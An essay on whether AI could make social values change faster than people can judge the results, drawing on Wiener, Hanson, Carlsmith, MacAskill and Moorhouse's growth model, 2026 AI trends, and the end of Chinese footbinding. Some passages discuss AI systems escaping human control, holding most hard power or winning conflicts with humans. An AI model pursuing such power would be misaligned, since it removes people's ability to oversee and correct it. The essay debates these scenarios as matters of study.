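# The speed of AI-driven value change and the time left for deliberation

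## The argument that values could change too fast

Value change is a lasting shift in what people, or AI systems, hold to be good, right or worth pursuing. Opinion on divorce, duelling and the beating of schoolchildren has reversed in many countries, usually over several decades or longer. Some of this change comes from deliberation, in which people weigh reasons for and against a norm before or while it spreads. Another part is value drift, which nobody directs and which need not follow from better arguments.

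Writers on advanced AI have asked whether values might begin to change faster than people can judge the results. Their worry comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Values change from one generation to the next.
2. The change has usually been slow, and the slowness has let people argue about a new norm, gain experience of living under it and correct mistakes.
3. AI could greatly raise the pace.
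4. Human learning would not speed up to match.
5. Mistaken norms could therefore spread through a whole society before anyone could detect the mistake.

Few people dispute that values change between generations. It is harder to establish that the slowness of past changes helped, because that requires showing both that they took decades and that people used the time to find and fix errors. Many bad norms lasted for centuries without any time pressure, so slowness at best makes correction possible.

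The two premises about AI describe what some call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up while human thought, learning and institutions do not. In some forecasts, AI compresses a century of technological change into a decade. The claim that values would change as fast as the technology is a further step.

The conclusion also assumes that some new norms are mistakes. If every new norm were an improvement, faster spread would only be beneficial. Even if only some are improvements, each year of delay in adopting them prolongs the harm to people who suffer under the old norms.

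### Adoption, feedback and correction time

Three measures make the argument precise enough to check against cases. Adoption time is how long a new norm takes to go from a minority view to the majority view. Feedback time is how long the main effects of living under the norm take to become visible. Correction time is how long a society takes to revise the norm once its faults are visible.

Feedback time is the hardest of these to shorten, because biology sets a minimum for many norms. Suppose parents in some country come to believe that nobody should ever refuse a small child anything. Some effects might show within months, in the child's sleep or temper. But it takes about twenty years to see whether the child becomes an adult who can hold a job and keep a friend, and longer still to see how that adult treats children of their own. Some diseases are similarly slow to appear. Lung cancer,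 for example, took some twenty years to appear in asbestos workers. Other norms have no such minimum. A household that bans phones from the dinner table will know within weeks how it likes the rule.

Better statistics can provide some of this knowledge sooner. Researchers who follow children from birth look for early signs of how the children will turn out, and AI may make them much better at finding those signs. But they can learn which signs matter only from people who have already grown up, and those people grew up under the old norm.

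Research on how long mistakes take to correct began with technologies. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) traces this idea through later work on responsible innovation. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives one reason why control becomes slow. People and institutions adapt their behaviour to the technology, and groups form that have an interest in keeping it. Norms probably gather defenders in the same way; parents who raised their children under a norm, for example, have a strong motive not to find out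 that it did harm.

Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma. One that Genus and Stirling consider neglected is to keep options open, for instance by building a system from many small units instead of a few very large ones. The nearest equivalent for a norm is for part of the population to keep living the old way, which gives everyone else something to compare with and a working practice to return to.

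### The same norm at two speeds

Take a norm about child-rearing with an adoption time of 60 years and a feedback time of 25. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let 5% of households hold the norm at the start, and let it spread along the S-shaped curve that students of diffusion often use, so that the share of households holding it after *t* years is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + 19^(1 − *t*/*A*)),

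where *A* is the adoption time. At *t* = 0 the formula gives 5%, and at *t* = *A* it gives 50%. Now let the same norm spread ten times faster, with an adoption time of 6 years. The feedback time stays at 25, because the children grow no faster than before.

| | Adoption time 60 years | Adoption time 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of households holding the norm in year 25, when its main effects first show | 15% | over 99.9% |
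| When the norm wins a majority | 35 years after the first evidence | 19 years before the first evidence |
| Children born under the norm by year 25, in full years of national births | 2.3 | 18.9 |

(The last row assumes a constant number of births, spread evenly over households.)

In the slow case, the first children raised under the norm reach adulthood while 85% of households still live the old way. Anyone can compare the two groups, and most people have yet to decide whether to adopt the norm. In the fast case, almost nobody still lives the old way, so there is almost no one to compare them with, and about eight times as many children have had the new upbringing before its main effects appear in anyone.

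The order of events flips as soon as adoption takes less time than feedback, which in this example requires a speed-up of only 2.4 times. At the tenfold pace, a society could also go through four such changes in a row during the 25 years that the first test takes. If the grown children then had troubles, researchers would struggle to say which of the four norms, or which combination of them, was the cause.

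Correction might speed up too. If a norm can win a majority in six years, perhaps its repeal can as well, and the whole error would then last about 31 years. Slower societies have often taken longer than that to abandon a bad norm. The case against speed therefore depends more on how many people an error reaches before anyone can see it than on how long the error lasts. A quick repeal does nothing for those who have already grown up under the norm.

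The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that adoption is independent of feedback. People often take up a practice after seeing how it turned out for their neighbours, and a norm that spreads only in this way cannot spread faster than evidence of its effects appears, however fast technology changes. The argument therefore applies to norms that people adopt for other reasons, such as prestige, economic pressure or a persuasive case made before the results are known.

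### Wiener: criticism that comes too late

Norbert Wiener worried about the mismatch between fast machines and slow human judgement. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. He lectured on the mismatch in Chicago in December 1959 and published the lecture in *Science* the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues against the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them and so always remain open to human interference.

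Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he argued that this understanding could come too late. A machine that acts much faster than its makers may finish its task long before they understand how it did so, and their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared them to a driver whose car has hit the wall by the time he reacts. He had some evidence for his concern. Checkers programs of the day learned from the record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the people who had programmed them.

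The part of Wiener's lecture closest to the argument about values is his point that the power to stop a machine is useless to someone who does not know that it needs stopping. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because the brain receives no signal about the position of the limbs. The owner of an automatic bottle factory set to maximum output can halt production at any time, but he may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Those six months are a feedback time, and the unsold bottles correspond to the children in the last row of the table.

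Norbert Wiener advised that human understanding should develop in step with the performance of the machines. Where people cannot intervene in time, he wrote, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they have put into the machine is the one they really desire. This advice suits a factory but is harder to apply to value change, because there the purpose itself changes. Anyone who fixed it in advance would risk lock-in, a state in which nobody can revise a set of values any more.

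Thirteen years later, the philosopher Hans Jonas described a related difficulty for whole societies. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973) argues that older ethics could assume that the good or harm of an act would appear close to the act, among people alive at the same time. The effects of modern technology accumulate, so those who act later face a different situation from those who acted first. Societies then meet only unprecedented situations, "for which the lessons of experience are powerless". Jonas's subject was the failure of foresight, whereas Alvin Toffler's "future shock", a term from the same years, referred to the strain that rapid change puts on people. Even slow change would make experience a weaker guide if it led through unfamiliar situations, but speed makes the problem worse because the evidence arrives after the conditions it describes have gone.

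### Hanson: an old conflict between generations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, agrees that change is likely to accelerate but denies that AI is the root of the problem. He argued this in a short response to Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). Their chapter reviewed the evidence for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and for a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. They argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could benefit humanity enormously.

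Hanson's 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion* starts from three long-run trends. Humanity's total power and capacity has grown, which long ago meant larger populations and more recently has meant higher incomes as well. This growth has accelerated in steps, at the transitions from primates to humans, to farmers, and to industry. Values, as people express them in words and deeds, have also changed, and did so faster when capacity changed faster. Many of the earlier changes in values were genetic, while most present ones are cultural.

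Hanson adds that lifespans have stayed constant or lengthened, so people see more change in a lifetime than they used to, and older people increasingly share the world with more powerful younger people whose values they dislike. He sees the fear of AI as a case of this. He quotes a passage in which Muehlhauser and Salamon describe machines that outdo humans in manufacturing, science and strategy, and replaces its references to machines and AI with "descendants". He thinks the worry still applies after this change, so it matters little whether the descendants are machines or biological, or whether their advantage comes from intelligence or physical power.

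Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted more control over the values of AI. They wanted it to have a transparent design and a stable, desirable goal, and they wanted progress to slow until someone knows how to build it. Hanson called this "value totalitarianism", by analogy with governments that give up economic growth to keep political control. He conceded that AI makes a difference here, because such thorough control of values seems feasible only for minds that people design. But transparent designs would also need to be among the early and efficient ones, and either every team would have to agree to use good values or the first successful team would have to stop all the others. Hanson doubted that the plan could work and distrusted the concentration of power it required, but he accepted that it belonged among the options.

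Hanson's 2023 Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, considers an AI-dominated economy that grows far faster than today's, in which living people might go through changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. At about the same time, he forecast that technological and economic change would speed up more than fiftyfold, and he expected culture to change at roughly the same rate.

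The forecast extrapolates from economic history. Hanson estimates that the human population doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers and about every 1,000 years among farmers, and that the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years in the industrial era. After one more step of similar size, the economy may double "every few months or faster", according to a passage quoted in the critical response *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. Doubling every three and a half months is about fifty times as fast as doubling every fifteen years. At that pace, a life of eighty years would span as much change as 4,000 years at the present rate, and the 60-year adoption time in the worked example would shrink to 14 months.

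Two past transitions are a weak basis for predicting a third, and Hanson dates it loosely, to the next century or so in one place and to the next few centuries in another. The step from economies to values is weaker still. He asserts that values have changed faster when capacity did, but he does not measure this in the comment, and it is not obvious what the unit would be. The argument also depends on how values change. If people form their values young and mostly keep them, a population's average view shifts through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people with other views take their place. The pace of human value change would then depend on births and deaths, however much AI sped up growth.

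Hanson's complaint also differs from the argument about error. He describes a conflict in which older people lose ground whether or not the younger ones are right, and his three trends don't show that slow change was good at weeding out mistakes. In a critique, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reads him as denying that rational reflection had much to do with past changes in values, which Hanson attributes to competition, contingency and economic, social and technological change. If that is right, speed threatens less than it seems to, because there was never much deliberation to lose. But competition between groups also takes time, since it can remove a harmful norm only after the harm has taken effect. This point is close to Hanson's own later concern with cultural drift.

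### Pace and kind

Many readers reject the comparison with descendants. One reply to the 2012 comment notes that people can call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design their "child" without owing it what they owe a child. Someone has to show that AI systems resemble descendants in the respects that matter. According to another reply, human generations have quarrelled over questions like which god to believe in and whom it is permissible to kill, but a plan to turn the Earth and its inhabitants into computing hardware would be a break with all of that. The same reply adds that people rarely have both the power and the wish to exterminate their ancestors.

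Hanson answers that AI will not be so alien. AIs, he writes in the Quillette essay, "would be designed and evolved to think and act roughly like humans", because they have to fit into social roles that humans have shaped. He adds that fear of punishment and disapproval restrains people more than ingrained altruism does, and he expects much the same restraints to work on AIs. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, because a system trained to fit the human economy need not have human-like values, and legal incentives may stop working if AIs hold most of the hard power.

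Carlsmith takes more seriously the suggestion that human values would drift a long way even without AI, but he draws the opposite lesson from it. If the default human future would look worthless to people now, even after full reflection, then those who care about the future have a reason to want more control over it. Hanson often points out that people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix the values of their successors. Carlsmith replies that almost any being is glad of the process that gave it its values, including a being that wants to maximise suffering, so the gladness proves nothing. He would ask instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection. If Aristotle could have heard the case against slavery and come to agree with it, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

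That test provides a workable definition of "mistake" in the argument's conclusion. A new norm is a mistake if the people who held the old one would still reject it after learning everything relevant and thinking it through. They would need to learn how the norm affects the people who live under it, which takes about twenty years for a norm about children.

How fast values change and what kind of values result can vary independently. AI systems with thoroughly human values could still help a society change its norms in less time than a child takes to grow up, and alien values could take two centuries to take hold. No past society has had members with nonhuman values, so history offers little evidence about what kind of values might result. It offers a good deal of evidence about pace, which the following cases examine.

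## A century of change in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed defence of the forecast that AI could compress a century of technological change into a decade. William MacAskill is a philosopher and Fin Moorhouse a researcher at Forethought, which studies how the world might prepare for advanced AI. The paper begins with a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times as fast.

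In this replay, astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks". The president and his advisers actually had about six days between learning of the missiles and announcing a blockade, which the replay would cut to about 14 hours.

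Decolonisation bears more directly on values. In the replay, the European empires dissolve and thirty new states become independent and write constitutions within a single year. In the actual twentieth century, a country that became independent in the 1970s could see how constitutions from the 1950s had worked. In the replay, those earlier constitutions would be only about two years old, which is hardly enough time for one election, let alone a peaceful change of government.

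### Uniform and asymmetric acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every process in history sped up tenfold, history would take the same course, only faster. If children in the worked example had also grown up ten times faster, the first evidence about the new norm would have arrived after two and a half years, when 15% of households held it, the same share as in the slow case.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration to be uneven, with institutions lagging partly because many keep fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. AI advisers might help people keep up, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional timetables to keep limiting how good decisions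 can be.

They also illustrate this asymmetric acceleration with an equivalent scenario, in which technology advances from 1925 to 2025 at its actual pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of normal waking time. People would have to understand, debate and vote on the same inventions in those reduced hours.

The picture of a world of long sleepers shows how little time people would have to think, but it leaves out how late the evidence would arrive. In that world, technology advances by only twenty years in the twenty years children take to grow up, so the results of a new upbringing arrive no later relative to technology than they normally would, and people just have fewer waking hours to study them. In a real tenfold acceleration, technology makes two centuries' worth of progress at the old pace before those children are adults.

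### How the growth estimate works

The case that such an acceleration is likely rests on a comparison between two kinds of research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse build it up as follows:

1. The computation that goes into the largest AI training runs grows about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Together, "effective" training compute grows more than tenfold a year.
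2. Suppose developers use all of that progress to run models of the same ability more cheaply. The cost of running them then falls about tenfold a year.
3. The hardware available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year. With each model costing a tenth as much, the number of AI researchers that developers can run grows 25 times a year.
4. The effective number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year at most.

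The second step is the least certain. A footnote cites research on scaling that suggests a weaker relation, in which halving the running cost takes four times the effective training compute. That would reduce the 25-fold growth to about 8-fold, which is still far above 4%. Prices support the higher figure, since the cost of a given level of performance on one broad test fell about 500-fold in less than three years.

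Growth of 25 times a year makes little difference while AI contributes little to research. It starts to matter at parity, when AI contributes as much as all human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades. They expect the accelerated decade to begin soon after parity, so they are not forecasting a century of progress between 2025 and 2035.

To find out how much research effort the accelerated decade would need, they use a standard model from growth economics:

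*g* = *k* × *S*^0.75 / *T*^2.4

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *S* is research effort, *T* is the level of technology already reached and *k* is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and dividing by *T*^2.4 accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. To make technology grow ten times faster immediately, *S* has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To hold that pace as ideas get harder to find, *S* must then grow by 40% a year, ten times its usual 4%, which multiplies it by about 29 over the decade. Together, the two increases multiply research effort by a little over 600.

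In their conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and AI does not speed up its own development. Even so, after parity, AI research effort grows fivefold each year, or by a factor of about ten million over ten years. That is far more than 600, and in the model it is enough for over three centuries of progress.

The obvious objection is that research also needs laboratories, clinical trials and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance quickly without them, and that abundant thinking would make each experiment more useful. They also raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to be safe. In a footnote, they calculate that if extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel, the ten-million-fold increase yields technological growth of 19.6% a year, above the 15% needed for a tenfold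 acceleration. But this calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede in the footnote that the case "no longer seems clear" when it is included.

The estimate therefore assumes that current trends continue until parity, that AI effort can replace human effort across most of research, that the world does not agree to slow down, and that returns to extra thinking diminish slowly. The last assumption is the most important, because the huge multipliers matter only if the thousandth AI researcher on a problem still adds something.

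### From fast technology to fast value change

All of this concerns research, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's model doesn't cover how a population comes to hold a new norm. They still include secular human rights, feminism, environmentalism, fascism and Maoism among the developments they compress into a decade, and they ask the reader to imagine social change speeding up as well. The point about asymmetry counts against this extension, because if human thought and learning keep their old pace, value change that works through them should too.

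Cohort replacement gives a rough idea of how slowly values could change. Suppose people settle their values at twenty and die at eighty, with equal numbers at every age. Even if every new adult accepted a norm that every older adult rejected, it would take thirty years for most adults to hold it. If technology advanced by a century each decade, it would advance by three centuries in that time. For values to change within the decade, people must change their minds in mid-life, or their values must change in a way that requires little reflection.

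Robin Hanson, the economist who sees the fear of AI as a fear of one's descendants, thinks values have mostly changed by the second route. In 2023 he recorded a series of conversations about AI with people who worry about it, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson calls argument a relatively weak cause of value change and thinks people tend to go along with the world as it changes around them.

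Hanson supports his claim that culture changes roughly as fast as the economy with evidence from anthropology, which shows how widely human cultures vary, and from the great transitions. Foragers who became farmers adopted farmers' values, such as respect for hierarchy and obedience, and as people have grown richer they have partly returned to foragers' values outside work. These examples make it plausible that values respond to the economy, but they provide little evidence about the ratio of the two speeds, on which the compressed century depends.

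In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson distinguishes work from other parts of culture. He argues that competition between firms has made technology and work change far faster over the past few centuries, while keeping work practices suited to their purpose. People used their new wealth to shield love, friendship, parenting and governance from this competitive pressure. In his view, those parts of life have also changed quickly, but they have drifted because little selects for norms that work. If he is right, norms about children or marriage do not change in any fixed ratio to economic growth, and the effects of these norms also take the longest to appear.

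Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that value drift has driven long-run social change. His main example is the Neolithic Revolution, the shift from foraging to farming. Farming societies were more unequal and kept more slaves than foraging ones, but he does not think this happened because people first came to favour inequality or slavery more. He thinks the new economy caused such changes in values to a significant degree. He guesses that the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC if technology and the economy had stood still, though he judges the difference intuitively and does not measure it.

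Another participant in the discussion countered that vegetarianism has for centuries been much more common in India than in southern China, though the two have fairly similar climates and crops. Garfinkel accepted that such differences can matter a great deal and last for a thousand years, but still thinks technology has mattered more over very long periods.

Garfinkel and Hanson can both be right. Garfinkel denies that changing values drive history, while Hanson claims that values change when the economy does. Together, their positions strengthen the worry about speed, because a technological shock could change people's values without anyone having argued for the change. Neither estimates how long values take to catch up with technology. The transition to farming took thousands of years in many regions, so values that lagged by a century would still have seemed to keep pace. If a century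 of change were compressed into a decade, even a twenty-year lag would mean that most of the value change came after the technology had arrived.

### The pace of AI in 2026

The technological half of the forecast has held up well since March 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse relied on a trend in which the length of tasks that leading AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes, doubled about every seven months. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), but later lowered its estimates of task length for recent models by up to a fifth. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of a little over four months on a stricter version of the measure. METR now considers results above 16 hours unreliable because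 too few of its tasks are that long.

Some benchmark scores have risen even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, recorded a best score of about 0.5% at the launch in March 2026 and 62.7% in September. Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, have risen more steadily. According to Epoch's September 2026 data, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is rapid but shows no sign yet of further acceleration.

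AI could supply that acceleration by improving itself, and developers already use it for part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, and since 2025 have used agents that write and edit whole files. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when this kind of help becomes an acceleration that sustains itself without any growth in human labour or computing power.

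Their answer uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, with an elasticity *a*. They also make AI systems more capable, with elasticity *b*, and more capable systems speed up the search, with elasticity *c*. Progress accelerates by itself if

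*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Without help from AI, the sum is just *a*, which is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, the condition holds if each extra point on Epoch's index raises AI research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop does not yet sustain itself, although the figure seems to be rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

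This result weakens the case for a compressed century less than one might expect, because MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario already leaves out the loop. The economists also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI systems, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs, and this distinction bears more directly on the case. AI could improve very fast at narrow capabilities while having little effect on hospitals, schools and the research that serves them.

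Firms' use of AI has grown more slowly than its capabilities. The share of US firms that report using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*) and the economist Alex Tabarrok (*AI and Employment*) published in August 2026. Over eight months, the length of tasks that METR finds AI can complete would have doubled about twice, even at the slower of the recent rates.

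Yet a rise of 4 percentage points in eight months is slow only by the standard of AI. On the S-shaped curve from the worked example, going from 18% to 22% in that time implies an adoption time of about eight years, with a majority of firms reached about three and a half years from now. Two data points are a poor basis for a curve, and using a tool differs from holding a norm. But a norm that spread at that rate would reach a majority of people long before the first children raised under it had grown up.

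### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put more weight on the 22%. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products that use them, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Only the first of these can happen as fast as laboratory research allows. Factories took some forty years to gain much from electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption is slower still. One widely used American tool for predicting sepsis looked good in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in an independent hospital study.

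If they are right, the decade after parity would bring many inventions but only gradual changes in daily life, and people would have much of the usual time to judge each change as it came. In their reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), forecasters at the AI Futures Project noted that doctors, lawyers and officials had begun using chatbots on their own initiative, often before their employers had a policy on it. They also argued that an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for outsiders to adopt anything. In a joint essay later that year, *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology*, members of both camps agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that it would stop being normal if such systems came soon.

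Narayanan and Kapoor's slow-diffusion argument is convincing for hospitals and factories, where adoption requires equipment, licences and new routines. It also fits electricity, which needed a power line to each house. The argument is weaker for values, which can spread without such changes. A parent can adopt a new view about discipline after an evening's conversation with a chatbot, and slogans and fashions in names can spread without new infrastructure. How far such conversations change people's moral views has to be tested by experiment.

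### Whose adaptation sets the limit

Hanson is relaxed about the pace for a different reason. As Lantz paraphrases him, the ability to adapt is one of the limits on change, so change will not happen faster than "we" can adapt. When the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said he meant the dominant actors in the economy, whoever they were. He thought those actors could still adapt if the economy doubled every year instead of every fifteen years. Mowshowitz thought people were only just coping with the current rate.

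Hanson's claim has some merit while people run the economy. A firm cannot profit from a machine that none of its staff can use, so human slowness holds back the machine's spread. This argument is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's and has the same weakness, because human slowness limits change only as long as the economy needs people. In *AI is Acceleration* Hanson expects AI eventually to replace almost all human labour and to win most conflicts with its human ancestors. The dominant actors would then be AI systems, or firms run by them, and these might adapt to a change in an afternoon. His limit would still hold, but it would no longer keep change to a pace that humans could follow.

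In another of the conversations, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worried mainly about the rate of change. He thought people could accept a change of 1% in each generation even if it eventually led somewhere very different, but that an abrupt replacement would leave them far less chance to influence what replaced them.

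## The end of footbinding in China

The end of footbinding was an abrupt change of the kind that worried Aaronson, though hardly anyone now regrets it. For nearly a thousand years, Chinese mothers bent their daughters' small toes under the sole and wrapped the foot tightly to stop it growing. In many places they stopped within a generation.

Binding usually began when a girl was between five and eight. The most extreme form broke the arch and left a foot about ten centimetres long, while a milder form broke only the toes. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) lists ulcers, gangrene and paralysis among the complications and repeats an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died. He writes that the custom began around the imperial palace in the Song dynasty (960–1279), spread outward from the capitals and down through the social classes over several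 centuries, and had become normal by the Ming dynasty (1368–1644).

### How fast the practice ended

The best-known figures come from a survey of more than 500 families in Ting Hsien, a conservative rural area about 200 km south of Beijing. In an essay quoted in Big Think's *How to Change Society*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah reported that 99% of women born before 1890 had bound feet and that none born after 1919 did. Mackie adds a figure of 94% for 1899. These must be birth years, although he writes as if the share of the whole population fell from 99% to zero between 1889 and 1919. In 1929 about half of all females in the survey still had bound feet, according to the World History Encyclopedia.

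Girls born in 1899 reached the age of binding around 1905, and those born in 1919 around 1925. Families in Ting Hsien therefore went from nearly all binding their daughters' feet to none doing so in about twenty years, and the adoption time of the new norm must have been even shorter.

Footbinding declined more slowly inland than in coastal cities, where families had mostly stopped by about 1920. *Economic correlates of footbinding*, a 2018 study by the anthropologist Melissa Brown's team, draws on interviews with more than 7,600 elderly women in 12 inland provinces. Of those born before 1943, 57% had had their feet bound at some time, if only for a day. The share fell between 1900 and 1950, at different times in different counties. Some of the slowness may come from averaging, because sudden local declines in different years can look like a gradual decline across a region.

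Footbinding may have declined fastest in Taiwan, then under Japanese rule. The blog essay *What led to the demise of foot binding* reports that 68% of adult women there had bound feet in 1905 and 11% in 1920. If these figures are right, many grown women must have unbound their feet, because births and deaths alone could hardly have produced such a fall in fifteen years.

### Centuries of objections

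Critics had objected to footbinding almost from the start. Appiah's lecture *The Life of Honor* (2012), on his book *The Honor Code* (2010), quotes a Song-dynasty writer who protested that small children, "innocent and without crime", had to suffer limitless pain. In a traditional proverb, one pair of tiny feet meant two wells full of tears. The Manchu rulers who conquered China in the seventeenth century opposed the practice, but their ban of 1665 failed despite severe penalties, and so did another in 1847. Liberal scholars condemned footbinding throughout the nineteenth century with no visible effect.

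New arguments therefore cannot explain why footbinding ended when it did. The three competing alternatives are changes in what families expected of each other, in what educated men found shameful, and in the price of cloth.

### Mackie's convention model

Mackie's explanation starts from parents who disliked binding and did it anyway. An American missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese thought the custom useless but felt obliged to follow it so that their daughters could marry properly. Mackie treats it as a convention, a practice that people follow because they expect others to follow it, like driving on a particular side of the road. His account has four steps:

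1. Parents want their daughters to marry, and families with sons expect a bride to have bound feet, which they take as a sign of chastity.
2. A family that stops binding alone puts its daughter's marriage at risk. No family stops alone, even if all of them would prefer a world without binding.
3. Families can escape together. Members of the anti-footbinding societies pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons provided husbands for the daughters with natural feet.
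4. Once enough families have changed, binding becomes the worse choice for everyone else, and the rest follow quickly.

Because of this dependence on other families, footbinding differs from an issue like same-sex marriage, on which people can change their minds one at a time.

To illustrate the threshold with invented numbers, suppose a family can marry its children into any of 100 others, of which *m* leave their daughters' feet natural. Outcomes are scored in points, with zero for the situation in which everyone binds. Binding is worth 0.4 × *m*, because Mackie assumes that bound feet bring more advantage the rarer they are. Natural feet are worth *m* − 30, because a daughter's prospects improve with every family that would accept her. Then suppose a campaign convinces people that binding is worth 8 points less than they thought and natural feet 8 points more.

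| Other families with natural feet | Binding | Natural feet | Binding, after the campaign | Natural feet, after the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −30 | −8 | −22 |
| 30 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 40 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 28 |
| 100 | 40 | 70 | 32 | 78 |

Before the campaign, a family's score falls from 0 to −30 if it gives up binding alone, but if all families gave it up, each would score 70. If 41 families pledge to stop, each has 40 others to marry into and scores 10, up from 0. Families outside the group still do better by binding until 50 others have stopped, which is the tipping point. The campaign lowers the tipping point to 24. Since 41 families have already pledged, every other family now gains by joining them, and each family that switches makes switching more attractive for the next.

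The example also shows a weakness in the pledge. Mackie writes that members are no longer tempted to break it once the group is large enough to make them better off than before. But with these numbers, a member of the group of 41 would score 16 by quietly binding his daughter's feet and only 10 by keeping his word, so the temptation lasts until the tipping point. Something else must hold the group together until then. Mackie's answer is that members pledged in public, where breaking a promise would damage the family's honour, and the first groups pledged within church congregations.

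The historical campaign matches the model fairly well. Missionaries founded the first society in 1874 and borrowed the pledge from the American temperance movement. Western women founded the national Natural Foot Society in the 1890s, and a Chinese society set up headquarters in Shanghai in 1897 and eventually had 300,000 members. China had some 400 million people, so fewer than one in a thousand belonged to it, and the pledges could have tipped a marriage market directly only where members lived close together. Mackie argues that neighbouring marriage markets overlap and that natural feet could spread from one to the next.

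Mackie built the model to explain footbinding in China, so its success there is weak evidence for it. Better support comes from female genital cutting, which he considers the same kind of trap. In a 1980 survey of Somali university students, 60% of the women wanted to abolish the practice, but 66% planned to have it done to their daughters. In 1998 Mackie learned that villages in Senegal had devised their own pledges against cutting without knowing of his article.

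### Appiah and national honour

Mackie's model explains how a change could spread, but not why educated Chinese took up the cause in the 1890s, when they had known the arguments against footbinding for centuries. Appiah's answer is honour, which he defined in a Big Think interview as an entitlement to respect under some code. He sees the end of footbinding as a moral revolution, a fast and lasting reversal of a society's judgement on an established practice. His other examples include British workers turning against slavery and the end of duelling in England, where gentlemen fought duels for about three centuries although the practice was contrary to Church teaching, law and reason.

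Since the Opium War of the early 1840s, foreign armies had repeatedly defeated China on its own soil. Reformers from the scholar class that supplied the empire's officials looked for the causes of this weakness. Some of their arguments against binding were practical: women with bound feet could not run from invaders, and stronger mothers would have healthier children. But the reformer Kang Youwei began and ended his appeal to the throne with the ridicule that binding brought on China, complaining at the start that the custom made the country "a laughingstock in the eyes of foreigners".

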